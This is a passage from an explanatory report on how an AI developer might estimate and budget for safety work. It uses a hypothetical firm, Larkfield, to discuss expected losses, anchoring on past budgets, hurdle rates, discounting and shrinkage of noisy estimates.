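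The ALE is much better than the most likely loss, because it takes account of a disaster expected once in 30 years. It also corrects the opposite habit of looking only at how bad an incident would be, which the FAIR Institute, the home of a related method, warns against. But the ALE is a single number, which Soo Hoo considers both its appeal and its main drawback, since it can't distinguish frequent small losses from rare catastrophic ones. The *Handbook of Information Security Management* gives the example of a million-dollar loss expected once in 10,000 years, which comes to 100 dollars a year. A 10 dollar loss ten times a year has the same ALE but wouldn't threaten any company's survival.

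Another defect of the 1979 guideline is that it rounds losses and frequencies to factors of ten, on the grounds that such rough estimates are accurate enough in most cases. Its scales stop at losses of 100 million dollars and frequencies of once in 300 years, so the billion-dollar incident at Larkfield is off the scale. If the finance staff entered it as 100 million dollars and left the other figures unrounded, the pilot's expected benefit would fall to 2.8 million dollars and its ratio to 1.4, just below the feature's.

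Checking estimates against later results is a slow way to correct bad ones. Cisco's *Quantifying Security Incidents* (2018) compares a company's expected annual loss with its actual loss, but for an incident expected once in 30 years, the comparison would need several decades of data to be very informative.

In workplace safety the usual single number is a return on investment. The Institute for Work & Health's *Estimating the financial return on employers’ investments in the prevention of work* (2022), a briefing about large employers in Ontario, gives average returns of 24 percent in manufacturing, 34 percent in construction and 114 percent in transport. (The transport benefits and costs in the briefing actually work out at 125 percent.)

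Most of the benefit in these figures is assumed rather than measured. The researchers counted how many fewer injury claims each employer had than the average for similar companies, and multiplied that number by the average direct cost of a claim. They then assumed that indirect savings were twice the direct savings, and that intangible benefits such as morale and reputation were worth as much as the direct and indirect savings together. Each dollar of direct savings therefore counted as six dollars of benefit. Without the intangible benefits, the benefit-cost ratio in manufacturing would be 0.62 instead of 1.24.

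The researchers also chose only employers with very low injury rates and assigned each one the average safety spending of its sector, so the study can't show that companies that spend more have fewer injuries. Even with these strong performers and the generous assumptions, 41 percent of the manufacturers got back less than they spent. The Institute for Work & Health notes that its results broadly agree with earlier research, but two of those studies, which found returns of about two dollars for every dollar spent, relied on managers' estimates of the ratio.

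Matthew Hallowell, a civil engineering professor who presented the construction research in ENR, says there is no single statistically reliable way to measure how safety affects profits. Among the 34 client companies that gave his group data for 2013 to 2023, deaths were too rare to produce a meaningful financial result. An AI developer that has had only a few serious incidents has even less data to work with.

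### When somebody has made up the probability

The case for the pilot depends heavily on a 1 percent estimate that someone at Larkfield guessed. A sceptical CFO could object that guesses like this can justify anything. If the safety staff had guessed 2 percent, the expected benefit would have been 21.8 million dollars. They could also add 1 million dollars to the value of any proposal by claiming it had a one in a million chance of preventing a trillion-dollar catastrophe.

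Larkfield can answer much of this objection by calculating the break-even probability, at which the expected benefit equals the cost. The pilot costs 2 million dollars and preventing the smaller incident is worth 1.8 million, so preventing the larger one only has to be worth 0.2 million, which is 0.02 percent of 1 billion. The pilot therefore breaks even if the probability is 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 percent. To match the feature's ratio of 1.5, it needs a probability of 0.12 percent, or about 1 in 800, so the CFO can doubt the 1 percent estimate and only has to accept that the true figure is above 1 in 800.

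That seems to leave an enormous margin for error, but the calculation holds every other input fixed. A sensitivity test changes the other inputs as well. Network World's *ALEatory ALE*, which recommends such tests for every method that uses estimated costs and probabilities, gives an example in which an insurer's break-even point could be as low as about 1,600 dollars or as high as about 11,800. For the pilot, a test might look like this:

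| Change to the estimate | Expected benefit | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8 million dollars | 5.9 |
| The chance of preventing the smaller incident is 4.5 percent, not 9 percent | 10.9 million dollars | 5.5 |
| The pilot costs 4 million dollars, not 2 million | 11.8 million dollars | 3.0 |
| The larger incident would cost 200 million dollars, not 1 billion | 3.8 million dollars | 1.9 |
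| The chance of preventing the larger incident is 0.1 percent, not 1 percent | 2.8 million dollars | 1.4 |
| Both chances are a tenth of the estimate | 1.2 million dollars | 0.6 |

If the software works badly, it will prevent fewer incidents of both kinds. The pilot then breaks even at about 17 percent of the claimed effect, so the staff can be wrong by a factor of six, not fifty. They estimate that the software would prevent 60 percent of the smaller incidents and half of the larger ones, which is a lot for an untried tool. If it reduced both by only 9.4 percent, as the Californian inspections reduced injury claims, the expected benefit would be about 2.2 million dollars, barely more than the cost. Inspections and monitoring software have little in common, but the comparison suggests that Larkfield should question the claimed effect at least as hard as the probability of disaster.

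The staff should also give a range and a reason for each guess. If they can defend any probability from 0.05 to 1 percent for the larger incident, the pilot's ratio lies between about 1.2 and 5.9. The pilot is then probably worth its cost, but it may or may not beat the feature. The product team must follow the same rules. If safety staff may count a 1 percent chance of preventing a billion-dollar loss, the product team may count a 1 percent chance that its feature earns a billion dollars, as long as it also reports a break-even probability.

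Estimates of this kind don't always justify much more spending on safety. Soo Hoo built a model of computer security from public reports of losses, and it supported only the cheapest additional safeguards. He called this conclusion very weak, because many security experts believed the reports understated the harm.

Break-even probabilities are least useful when they are tiny. Nobody can tell whether the chance of some catastrophe is above or below one in a million, so an estimate that depends on the answer deserves little weight. A company can move the estimate towards the average for similar projects, which statisticians call shrinkage. Or it can pay for a small trial, then enlarge or stop it after learning more. The value of being able to make that choice later is called option value.

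## Keeping earlier figures from setting the budget

Larkfield's staff expect the larger monitoring pilot to return 5.9 times its cost, but the estimate only helps if it changes the budget. In many companies, this year's budget depends mostly on last year's. An earlier figure can also distort the estimate before anyone discusses the budget.

### Anchoring in the laboratory

The best-known demonstration of anchoring is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune to get a number between 0 and 100, asked people whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the United Nations, and then asked for their own estimates. The median estimate was 25 percent in the group that got a 10 and 45 percent in the group that got a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

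People can also anchor on a number they worked out themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median guess was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in the opposite order, while the correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and estimated the full product from that result.

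The same habit makes complicated systems look safer than they are. People start from the small chance that any one part fails and don't raise it enough to allow for the number of parts. Suppose Larkfield's agents use 50 tools, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of causing a serious fault in a given year. The chance of at least one such fault that year is about 39 percent.

Later research mostly confirms the effect. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a statistical summary of 2,601 results, puts the average effect at 0.825 standard deviations, and the effect stays large after a correction for journals' preference for positive findings. If estimates follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means the average person who sees a high anchor gives a higher estimate than about 80 percent of those who see a low one. But the results vary widely between studies, and the effect is weaker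 or absent when the anchor is a random number or measures something other than the quantity being estimated.

A number that people merely happen to see may not affect their judgment. Replication Index, a blog that checks psychological research, cites a replication in which such incidental anchors had an effect of only 0.04 standard deviations. A figure on a slide about office rents is therefore unlikely to influence the safety budget much. Last year's safety budget is more likely to influence it because it is in dollars, concerns the same team, and is the number everyone compares the new request with.

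Psychologists still disagree about why anchoring happens. Tversky and Kahneman thought people start from the anchor and stop adjusting too soon. A rival theory is that the anchor makes people think of evidence that fits it, so someone wondering whether a project could cost $10 million thinks of expensive projects.

If anchoring happens because people stop adjusting too soon, people with less time should stay closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested this in four studies with 898 participants and did not find the effect (*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*). They would discard the current version of the adjustment theory, though they still think theories of that type are more promising than others. The memory theory has problems too, since Harris and colleagues reported in 2019 that they could not replicate one of its key results.

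The two theories of anchoring imply different remedies. If people adjust too little from the earlier figure, more time to think should help. If they recall only evidence that fits the figure, searching for contrary evidence should help. Because neither theory is well established, it seems safer to keep the figure from the person making the estimate.

### An experiment on project estimates

Lorko, Servátka and Zhang (2019), in *Anchoring in Project Duration Estimation*, tested a task closer to a project plan. In each of three rounds, 93 people in a Sydney laboratory estimated how long they would need to judge 400 comparisons of two-digit numbers correctly, and then did the task. Before the first round only, the researchers asked 31 of them whether they would need more or less than 3 minutes, and asked 35 whether they would need more or less than 20. The other 27 got no such question. An exact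 estimate earned 4.50 Australian dollars, and each second of error cost 5 cents. The room had no clocks, and nobody learned how long they had taken.

| Group | Average estimate, round 1 | Actual time, round 1 | Average estimate, round 3 | Actual time, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low anchor (3 minutes) | 6.6 minutes | 12.5 minutes | 8.7 minutes | 10.5 minutes |
| No anchor | 9.6 minutes | 12.4 minutes | 10.1 minutes | 10.2 minutes |
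| High anchor (20 minutes) | 14.5 minutes | 13.2 minutes | 12.9 minutes | 11.0 minutes |

The anchors were 17 minutes apart, and they moved the average first estimates about 8 minutes apart. That difference is 47 percent of the gap between the anchors, and roughly 1.4 standard deviations when calculated from the published averages and spreads. In the third round the estimates still differed by about 4 minutes, down from 8, although nobody had mentioned the anchor since the start. The anchors had no detectable effect on how fast people worked.

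In the first round, the high anchor brought the average closer to the truth. People without an anchor were too optimistic by almost 3 minutes, while those with the high anchor were too pessimistic by just over 1 minute.

The anchors also affected memory. When Lorko and colleagues asked how long the last round had taken, the low-anchor group said 8.2 minutes on average and the high-anchor group 13.2, although the actual times were 10.1 and 10.9. A company that wants to know how long last year's evaluations took should therefore check its records instead of asking the people who ran them.

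Even people who had seen no anchor stayed close to their own first guess. In the third round, those who began with a low estimate still gave a median estimate of 7 minutes, compared with almost 12 for those who began high, though both groups worked at about the same speed. The participants were 21 years old on average and did a simple task for small sums, so the exact percentages will not apply to a safety budget.

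### Anchors in a safety budget

Larkfield's managers could meet at least four anchors in one budget round:

| Anchor | Example at Larkfield | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's sum | Safety took 6.3 million dollars last year, so the finance staff offer 6.6 million | New models and agents may have multiplied the need |
| A rival's percentage | Anthropic reported about 6 percent of its R&D computing, so Larkfield decides to double its own 3 percent | The rival may count different work and face different risks |
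| The first figure in a proposal | The staff first asked for 0.5 million dollars for the monitoring pilot, so 2 million looks like a fourfold overrun | The larger pilot covers most of the company's traffic |
| A round number | The chief executive suggests 5 million dollars for safety, although the requests now come to 8.5 million | Nobody has decided which work to drop |

A percentage that a developer pledges in public can become an anchor just as easily as one it reports.

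Last year's budget is probably the hardest earlier figure to ignore. In the McKinsey podcast *How to be objective about budgets*, partner Tim Koller describes an exercise in which two groups of executives divide a company's resources. Both groups see the same opportunities and payoffs, but only one sees the previous year's allocation, and their answers differ greatly. Koller gives no figures, so his account is closer to an anecdote than to an experiment.

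### What company records show

On the podcast, the business strategy professor Dan Lovallo says that for the median American company, the correlation between one year's division of money among business units and the next year's is about 0.93. A correlation of 1 would mean that the pattern did not change. In the third of companies that move money least, the correlation is 0.99. Koller adds that companies often plan a big shift in their June strategy and then return to the previous year's division in their October budget.

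A high correlation doesn't prove anchoring, since a unit whose needs stay the same should get a similar budget every year. *On a Spending Spree*, by Décaire and Sosyura, has more detailed evidence. They tracked 6.1 million advertising projects, worth $608.5 billion, at 539 companies from 2010 to 2019 and matched them with sales records from shops. They could not see the companies' internal budgets, so they used each company's spending in the previous year as a stand-in.

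One year's spending accounted for 91 percent of the variation in the next year's. This fits a survey in which 62 percent of executives said they used the previous year's budget as their reference point and did little to re-evaluate it.

Managers who had money left near the end of the financial year hurried to spend it. They had reason to, because those who left money unspent tended to get less the next year. Average spending rose by 44 percent in the last month, and managers with a surplus spent about 88 percent of it. The advertisements from that month brought in about 25 percent less revenue per dollar than the same company's other projects, and more of them lost money.

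By contrast, managers who ran out early cut their spending in the last month by 46 percent on average and almost stopped responding to their rivals' campaigns.

Décaire and Sosyura rule out several other explanations. The pattern also appears in companies whose financial year doesn't end in December, in private companies with no stock market forecasts to meet, and in companies that pay no tax. When a company moved the end of its financial year, the burst of spending moved with it. The burst mostly disappeared in companies whose year ended when television networks were selling their best advertising slots for the coming season, which suggests that companies waste money when they have it to spend but have nothing good to buy.

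How much blame the managers deserve is less clear. Huang, in *Discussion of "On a Spending Spree"*, asked for a sharper distinction between opportunism and rational decisions. A manager who spends a surplus to protect next year's work may be acting both opportunistically and rationally. Government agencies behave similarly. Liebman and Mahoney found that American federal agencies spent 4.9 times as much on procurement in the last week of the year as in an average week, and that their year-end computer projects were of lower quality.

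The same could happen to Larkfield's incident team. If a new model misbehaves more than expected and the money runs out in September, the team may have to stop work when the company needs it most. In a quiet year, the team might spend its last million in December on experiments it doesn't much need, which would raise the figure that anchors the next budget.

### Equal division among units

Managers also tend to divide money too evenly. Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo (2011), in *Corporate Capital Allocation*, found in company records that headquarters leaned towards giving every business unit the same amount. Economists had thought weak divisions got too much because of conflicts of interest between headquarters and division managers. Bardolet and colleagues therefore asked experienced managers to divide an invented company's money, where those conflicts could not arise. The managers' allocations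 still depended on how the company was split into divisions and subdivisions.

This bias can help or hurt a small safety team, depending on the organisation chart. Suppose Larkfield's managers divide the 20 million dollars evenly among product, infrastructure and research, and safety is one of four teams within research. Safety gets a quarter of a third, or about 1.7 million. If the chart lists safety as a fourth unit instead, it gets 5 million, even though the risks and the proposals are the same.

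Real managers only lean towards equal shares, so the difference would be smaller. Listing safety separately also stops helping once safety needs more than an equal share, as it would here if all 8.5 million dollars of requests deserved funding. If safety appeared as four units for monitoring, evaluation, research and incidents, an even split among seven units would give it 11.4 million, but the product team could split itself up too. Larkfield could check for this bias by having two groups of managers divide the money using lists that group the same items differently. If the totals for safety differ a lot, the managers are following the list more than the estimates.

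### When the need grows faster than the budget

To illustrate how an anchor affects spending over several years, suppose a company sets each safety budget at 60 percent of last year's budget plus 40 percent of this year's need, using invented weights. The company starts from a budget of 10 million dollars, and its need is 25 million in the first year and then doubles every year.

| Year | Need | Calculation | Budget | Share of the need covered |
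|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 million dollars | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 25 | 16 million dollars | 64 percent |
| 2 | 50 million dollars | 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 50 | 29.6 million dollars | 59 percent |
| 3 | 100 million dollars | 0.6 × 29.6 + 0.4 × 100 | 57.8 million dollars | 58 percent |

Over three years, the safety team receives about 72 million dollars less than it needs, even though its budget grows almost sixfold.

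If the need keeps doubling each year, the share of it that the budget covers settles near 57 percent. Call this share r. Last year's budget was r times last year's need, or r/2 times this year's need. The new budget gives last year's budget a weight of 0.6 and this year's need a weight of 0.4, so the new share is 0.6 × r/2 + 0.4. Setting this equal to r gives r = 0.4/0.7 ≈ 0.57.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If last year's budget had a weight of 90 percent, the budget would eventually cover only 18 percent of the need, and with a weight of 30 percent it would cover 82 percent. With the original weights, it would cover 88 percent if the need grew by only 10 percent a year. If the need stopped growing at 100 million dollars, the budget would reach 91 million three years later.

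In the model, a company also overspends on safety work when the need for it is falling. If the need fell from 100 million dollars to 50 million and the old budget had covered it in full, the new budget would be 80 million. An anchor on last year's budget therefore holds back spending on safety work only where the need for it is actually growing.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

The simplest remedy is to get independent estimates before anyone sees a figure. Lorko and colleagues recommend keeping planners from learning what managers and customers expect. In their experiment, estimates made without an anchor were right on average in the second and third rounds, but individual estimates were still off by 37 and 30 percent. Larkfield should therefore ask several people separately and average their answers. Finance staff probably know last year's budget, so some of the estimates should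 come from people who don't.

Choosing people who resist anchors is unlikely to work, because tests can't reliably identify them, as the title of *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* indicates. Rewarding accuracy is a doubtful remedy too. Anchoring had a smaller effect in studies that used incentives, but *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the large statistical summary, adds an experiment with 1,968 people in which incentives did not reduce it. Techniques meant to reduce the bias did help. It might also help to avoid settling the safety budget at the end of a long budget meeting, since *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports that anchors have more effect on people under mental strain.

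Asking estimators for a range before a best estimate removes an anchor they would otherwise create themselves. People who write down a best estimate first tend to set the ends of their range too close to it, which may be one reason CFOs' ranges are so narrow.

Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to name values that the true answer had a 10 percent chance of lying beyond, and it lay beyond them 24 percent of the time. They gave a second group such values and asked for the odds. This group gave an average probability of 34 percent to events that happened 26 percent of the time, which is a smaller and more cautious error. Larkfield could therefore ask for the chance that an evaluation will cost more than 3 million dollars before it asks for a best estimate. That figure can also act as an anchor, so Larkfield should ask about several values. This evidence is indirect because the questions were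 about facts such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking, not future costs.

Reference cases, which are records of similar past projects, have better support. Lorko and colleagues used participants' average time in one round to predict everyone's time in the next. This crude forecast was more accurate than people's own estimates 69 percent of the time. *Improving the accuracy of project schedules*, which reports a later experiment by the same group, found that historical averages reduced bias whether people saw them before or after making a first estimate. Larkfield can therefore collect independent estimates first and share the records afterwards. But the participants were repeating the same task, whereas an evaluation of a new kind of model may have no close precedent.

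A company with no good precedent can at least use several anchors. Lovallo says in the podcast that "the only way to fight an anchor is with a new anchor". He suggests making a rough forecast from outside figures, such as market growth, and comparing it with the company's own plan. He claims, without offering data, that the two are close about 80 percent of the time, so managers can spend their time on the cases where they differ.

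Koller would ask each unit what it would do with less money, 10 percent more and 25 percent more. For a safety team, these scenarios could do more harm than good, because they all start from the current budget. In the first year of the model, 25 percent more would be 12.5 million dollars, which is half of what the company needs and less than the anchored formula gives. The team should also describe what it would do with two or three times its budget.

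The most drastic remedy is zero-based budgeting, in which managers must justify every project from scratch. By the end of 2019, 35 percent of the listed companies in Décaire and Sosyura's sample had adopted it. In these companies, the year-end burst of spending and the poor results of late projects disappeared. The companies responded to rivals as quickly as before.

Managers disliked it, however. In anonymous Glassdoor reviews, their overall rating of the company fell by 3.3 percent after the change, while other employees' ratings barely moved. Décaire and Sosyura also warn that the method takes up more of managers' time, encourages lobbying and may discourage experiments.

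That last drawback matters most for early safety research, which is hard to justify project by project. Most companies that adopted zero-based budgeting did so to cut costs and improve efficiency. If Larkfield adopted it for the same reasons while its finance staff still judged projects by their most likely benefit, the monitoring pilot would lose even the protection that last year's budget gives it.

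### What last year's figure is good for

Old figures also carry information. Last year's budget reflects real salaries, real computing prices and a year of finding out what the work involves, while a new estimate may be a spreadsheet calculation by one enthusiastic person. If both figures are right on average and their errors are independent, the best combination weights each in proportion to one divided by the square of its typical error, so the more accurate figure gets more weight. For example, if last year's budget typically misses this year's need by 2 million dollars and the new estimate misses it by about 2.4 million, last year's budget should get about 60 percent of the weight and the new estimate about 40 percent.

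Most companies seem to rely too heavily on past budgets. *Resource re‐allocation capabilities in internal capital markets*, a study of listed companies that Lovallo worked on, found that moving more money between business segments was associated with higher profits across almost the whole sample. This is only a correlation, and well-run companies may find it easier to move money.

When the need is growing, last year's budget is no longer right on average, so Larkfield should update it before combining it with anything else. Suppose the company in the model knows that its agents handle twice as much traffic as last year and that monitoring work grows in proportion. It can first raise the old figure from $10 million to $20 million. The same weights then give 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 25, or $22 million instead of $16 million.

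## Comparing safety work with commercial projects

Even with good estimates, Larkfield still has to choose between very different projects, such as a new feature, software that monitors AI agents, and research that may take eight years to produce benefits. Companies usually estimate each project's value in money and then use a rule to rank the projects, and the choice of rule can reverse the ranking.

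### Ranking by total or by ratio

The product team's feature costs 20 million dollars and should return 30 million, a net gain of 10 million. The larger monitoring pilot costs 2 million and has an expected benefit of 11.8 million, a net gain of 9.8 million. The feature's net gain is slightly higher, but the pilot's expected benefit is 5.90 dollars per dollar spent, compared with 1.50 for the feature.

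Larkfield has only 20 million dollars to spend, so it should look for the combination of projects with the highest total return. If it can build a smaller version of the feature for 18 million at the same ratio of 1.5, the feature returns 27 million and the pilot adds 11.8 million, for a total of 38.8 million instead of 30 million. If the feature can't be made smaller, Larkfield has to choose between the two. The pilot's return plus the 18 million left over comes to 29.8 million, so the feature is 0.2 million ahead unless Larkfield finds another use for the leftover money.

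In the survey by Hoang and colleagues, companies that were short of capital relied less on hurdle rates. Twenty percent of their CFOs rated hurdle rates as very or highly important, compared with 45 percent of CFOs at other companies. Funding every project above a certain return requires enough money for all of them, so a company with a fixed sum has to rank its projects.

The payback period mattered most in companies whose divisions were in unrelated industries, where 80 percent of CFOs gave it a high rating. Headquarters in such companies knows less about each business, and Hoang and colleagues suggest that early cash helps it find out whether a manager's forecast was honest. Managers who know software sales well but have never worked on interpretability are in a similar position with a safety team, which has no early cash to show them.

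### Hurdle rates and distant benefits

A company can invest a dollar it has today, so a dollar that arrives later is worth less. To find today's value of a future benefit, finance staff divide it by (1 + r) once for each year of waiting, where r is the yearly return the company demands. A benefit of $10 million eight years away is worth $5.4 million today (10 / 1.08⁸) if r is 8 percent, and $2.3 million if r is 20 percent.

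| When the 10 million dollars arrives | Value today at 8 percent | Value today at 20 percent | Reduction from using the higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 1 year | 9.3 million | 8.3 million | 10 percent |
| In 3 years | 7.9 million | 5.8 million | 27 percent |
| In 8 years | 5.4 million | 2.3 million | 57 percent |
| In 15 years | 3.2 million | 0.6 million | 79 percent |

A research project that cost 3 million dollars and had this expected benefit after eight years would pass at 8 percent and fail at 20 percent. Larkfield's own research request, at 1.5 million, would pass at both rates, but its benefit-cost ratio would fall from 3.6 to about 1.6. The rate hardly matters for the monitoring pilot, because its benefits arrive within a year. A high hurdle rate therefore explains a company's neglect of research better than its neglect of monitoring.

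In finance textbooks, the hurdle rate for a project of ordinary risk equals the company's cost of capital, which is the average return that its lenders and shareholders expect. Many companies set it higher to offset exaggerated forecasts, and 53 percent of CFOs in the European survey rated this practice as important. Raising the rate from 8 to 20 percent lowers the present value of next year's forecast sales by only 10 percent, so a product manager who overstates those sales by 30 percent still gets a higher valuation than an honest forecast would have received at 8 percent. The same increase lowers the present value of a benefit eight years away by 57 percent, even if the researcher forecast it honestly.

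In *Corporate Discount Rates*, Gormsen and Huber (2025) studied the rates companies use. Their team read 74,000 paragraphs from companies' conference calls with financial analysts between 2002 and 2021. Hurdle rates averaged 15.7 percent, while companies' own estimates of their cost of capital averaged 8.4 percent. The software company Intuit, for example, told analysts in 2014 that its capital cost 9 to 9.5 percent and that it required a 15 percent return from projects.

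Part of that gap arises because many companies leave head office costs out of their project forecasts and raise the hurdle rate to compensate. In a later summary, *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (2025), Gormsen and Huber put the average gap at 3 percentage points.

Hurdle rates also change slowly. When a company's estimate of its cost of capital changed, its hurdle rate did not respond, on average, within two years. After three to four years, the hurdle rate had risen by a quarter of a point for each one-point increase in the cost of capital, and only about a third of companies had changed their rate. Gormsen and Huber found a nearly one-to-one relationship only over periods of more than ten years, although their summary says "beyond five years".

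The hurdle rate can therefore work like last year's budget, staying in use after the reasons for it no longer apply. A developer that chose 20 percent when borrowing was expensive may still apply it to research proposals years after borrowing has become cheap. The delay can also help research, because a company whose capital has become more expensive will keep using the old, lower rate for a while. Managers defend stable rates by arguing that they stop executives from expanding the company for the sake of it.

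These findings may not apply to AI developers. The companies in the data are large and publicly traded, and only about 3 percent of conference calls contained a usable figure. A young developer whose investors expect enormous returns may have a true cost of capital close to 20 percent.

### Benefits that arrive in bad times

One rate for every project ignores when the benefits arrive in another sense. Money is worth more to people in a recession than in a boom, so a project that pays off in bad times works partly as insurance. Gollier (2025), in *The Welfare Cost of Ignoring the Beta*, argues that such a project deserves a lower rate. A project's beta measures how strongly its benefits move with the economy. At a beta of 2, benefits tend to fall by 2 percent when total consumption falls by 1 percent. At zero they are unrelated to the economy, and below zero they rise when it shrinks. The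 rate for each project is

rate = risk-free rate + beta × risk premium

where the risk-free rate is the return on a safe loan and the premium is the extra return that people demand for bearing the economy's ups and downs. France requires this method for public investments, with a risk-free rate of 1.2 percent and a premium of 2 percent, both after inflation. Under those figures, 10 million dollars in eight years is worth 6.7 million today if its beta is 2, 9.1 million if its beta is zero, and 10.7 million if its beta is minus 1. In the last case the benefit is worth more than its expected amount, just as people pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back.

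In Gollier's model of a whole economy, using one discount rate for every project does people as much harm as a permanent 15 to 45 percent cut in their consumption, depending on the rate. These estimates depend on assumptions about rare economic disasters and how much projects differ. When he varied the assumptions for a single investor who used the average cost of capital, the loss ranged from 9 to 50 percent.

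Companies appear to make the same mistake. In *The WACC Fallacy*, Krüger, Landier and Thesmar (2015) reasoned that a conglomerate using one discount rate for all its divisions would invest too little in the safer ones and too much in the riskier ones. They found that riskier divisions did invest more.

Safety work should be discounted at less than the risk-free rate only if the incidents it prevents tend to happen when the economy is doing badly. If a misbehaving agent at Larkfield is equally likely to cause damage in a boom and in a recession, the benefit of stopping it has a beta of about zero, and the risk-free rate applies. The rate should be lower than that if the incident is large enough to cause a recession itself, for instance by disabling payment systems across a country.

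Some safety work may deserve a higher rate. The more customers use Larkfield's agents, the more damage a faulty one can do, and customers probably use them most when the economy is growing. Similarly, Gollier describes a well-known model of climate change in which damage is greatest if the future is prosperous, so the benefits of preventing it have a beta close to 1. He also estimates a beta of 2.10 for the American software industry, and the beta of routine monitoring that grows with software sales could be close to that.

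Project-specific rates can also be manipulated. Norway used them for large public projects from 1997 until a 2012 report warned that interested parties could choose assumptions to get the answer they wanted, and recommended a single rate of 4 percent. Larkfield's safety staff would also be tempted to call every project insurance. The finance staff could set two or three rates before they see any proposals and require a written reason for using the lowest. They could also rank the projects at both 8 and 20 percent, and debate the rate only if the ranking changes.

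### Why the highest estimates tend to disappoint

So far the pilot has looked better than the feature on almost every defensible calculation. There is a good reason to distrust that result even if nobody at Larkfield has exaggerated.

When a company estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate, it is more likely to pick a project if it has overestimated that project's value. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the chosen project will therefore, on average, be worth less than its estimate, even when the estimates are right on average before the choice.

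The shortfall can be large. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives results for a choice among three projects whose estimates have the same typical error. If the projects are in truth equally good, the winner falls short by 0.85 times that error on average. If their true values lie one typical error apart, the shortfall is 0.54, and the company picks the best project 73 percent of the time. At two errors apart, the shortfall is 0.21 and the company chooses correctly 92 percent of the time. (The original paper gave much smaller shortfalls for projects of unequal value, because of a mistake in a simulation.)

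Suppose three safety proposals each have a true benefit-cost ratio of 1.5, and Larkfield's estimates are typically off by 2. The highest of the three estimates will be about 3.2 on average. A manager who funds that proposal will get less than half of the benefit stated on the form, even though it is as good a choice as the other two.

The curse is worse for safety work than for products because safety estimates are noisier. If Larkfield compares four such safety proposals with a feature that has the same true ratio of 1.5 but a well-researched forecast, a safety proposal will usually rank first. A company that switches from most likely values to expected values, and then trusts every high one, replaces one bias with another.

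### Shrinking the estimates

The remedy is shrinkage, which moves an estimate further towards the average for similar projects the noisier it is. When true ratios and errors both follow a bell curve, the formula is

adjusted ratio = average + weight × (estimate − average)

weight = spread² / (spread² + noise²)

The spread is how much the true ratios of projects typically differ from their average, and the noise is the typical error of the estimate. Suppose projects at Larkfield have an average ratio of 1 and a spread of 1. If the pilot's estimate of 5.9 has a noise of 2, its weight is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2, and its adjusted ratio is 1 + 0.2 × 4.9 = 1.98. The feature's estimate of 1.5 has a noise of 0.5, so its weight is 0.8 and its adjusted ratio is 1.4. The pilot's ratio is still higher after the adjustment, but by 0.58 instead of 4.4.

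| Spread of true ratios | Noise in the pilot's estimate | Pilot, adjusted | Feature, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.98 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.29 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.98 | 1.47 |

With a noise of 4 and the original spread, the pilot ranks below the other project. Their ranking reverses at a noise of about 3.4. The safety and finance staff should therefore argue about how far off the estimate of 5.9 could be rather than whether 5.9 is large.

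Shrinkage also raises low estimates. A safety proposal with an estimated ratio of 0.2 and a noise of 2 moves up to 0.84. Someone who uses uncertainty only to mark safety work down leaves out these upward adjustments.

The bell curve fits safety work poorly. With an average of 1 and a spread of 1, fewer than one project in a million would have a true ratio as high as 5.9, so using the formula means assuming, before looking at the evidence, that the pilot's estimate is almost certainly wrong. The curve also implies that about one project in six does more harm than good. Quite plausibly, most safety projects achieve little and a few are worth many times their cost. If so, the formula lowers the estimates for the best ones too much. The same problem occurs in medicine. *Let’s Take About 15% Of The Top There* (2025), a statistics blog post, uses a bell curve to shrink clinical trial results but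 acknowledges that this is "demonstrably false", because extreme results are more common than the curve allows.

One way to allow for skewed ratios is to measure the spread and the noise as factors, so that a ratio can be three times too high or three times too low. If the ratios follow a skewed distribution called the lognormal and still average 1, the adjusted ratio is the estimate raised to the power of its weight, which is now calculated from the logarithms of the spread and the noise. Suppose that true ratios typically vary by a factor of three and that the pilot's estimate is typically off by the same factor. The weight is then one half, and the adjusted ratio is the square root of 5.9, or 2.4. If the estimate is typically off by a factor of ten, the adjusted ratio is 1.4, about the same as the feature's. The less restrictive assumption gives the pilot a higher adjusted ratio, but a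 very noisy estimate can still remove its advantage over the feature.

A more basic difficulty is estimating the average. Large internet companies can calculate it from their own records. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, 2026) reports that a form of shrinkage tested at Meta reduced bias more than existing methods did, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. Larkfield has no set of finished safety projects with known results. If it assumed that safety projects average a ratio of 3 instead of 1, the pilot's adjusted ratio at a noise of 4 would be 3.2 instead of 1.29, because at that level of noise the result depends mostly on the assumed average.

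Larkfield should still shrink its estimates, because using 5.9 unadjusted means assuming that the estimate has no error. But it should try shrinking them towards several averages to see whether the decision changes. If the decision does change, a small trial to reduce the noise may be more useful than further argument.

### When the forecast isn't the problem

A company can forecast well, discount sensibly and still spend little on safety. Low spending could have at least three other causes that better forecasting would not fix.

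The best-known problem is that some losses fall on outsiders. In a billion-dollar incident, 600 million dollars would fall on others, and Larkfield can leave that sum out of its calculation without misjudging its own interests. Greenfield and Partnoy (2025), in *The Externality of Discounted Externalities*, argue that companies would still do too little even if the law made them pay for all the harm they cause, because they discount future harm at a higher rate than society would. Their example is Boeing, two of whose 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. They put Boeing's cost of capital at about 10 percent and the appropriate rate for society at 5 percent or less. A 10 million dollar loss ten years away is worth 3.9 million today at 10 percent and 6.1 million at 5 percent, so society would pay over 50 percent more to prevent it.

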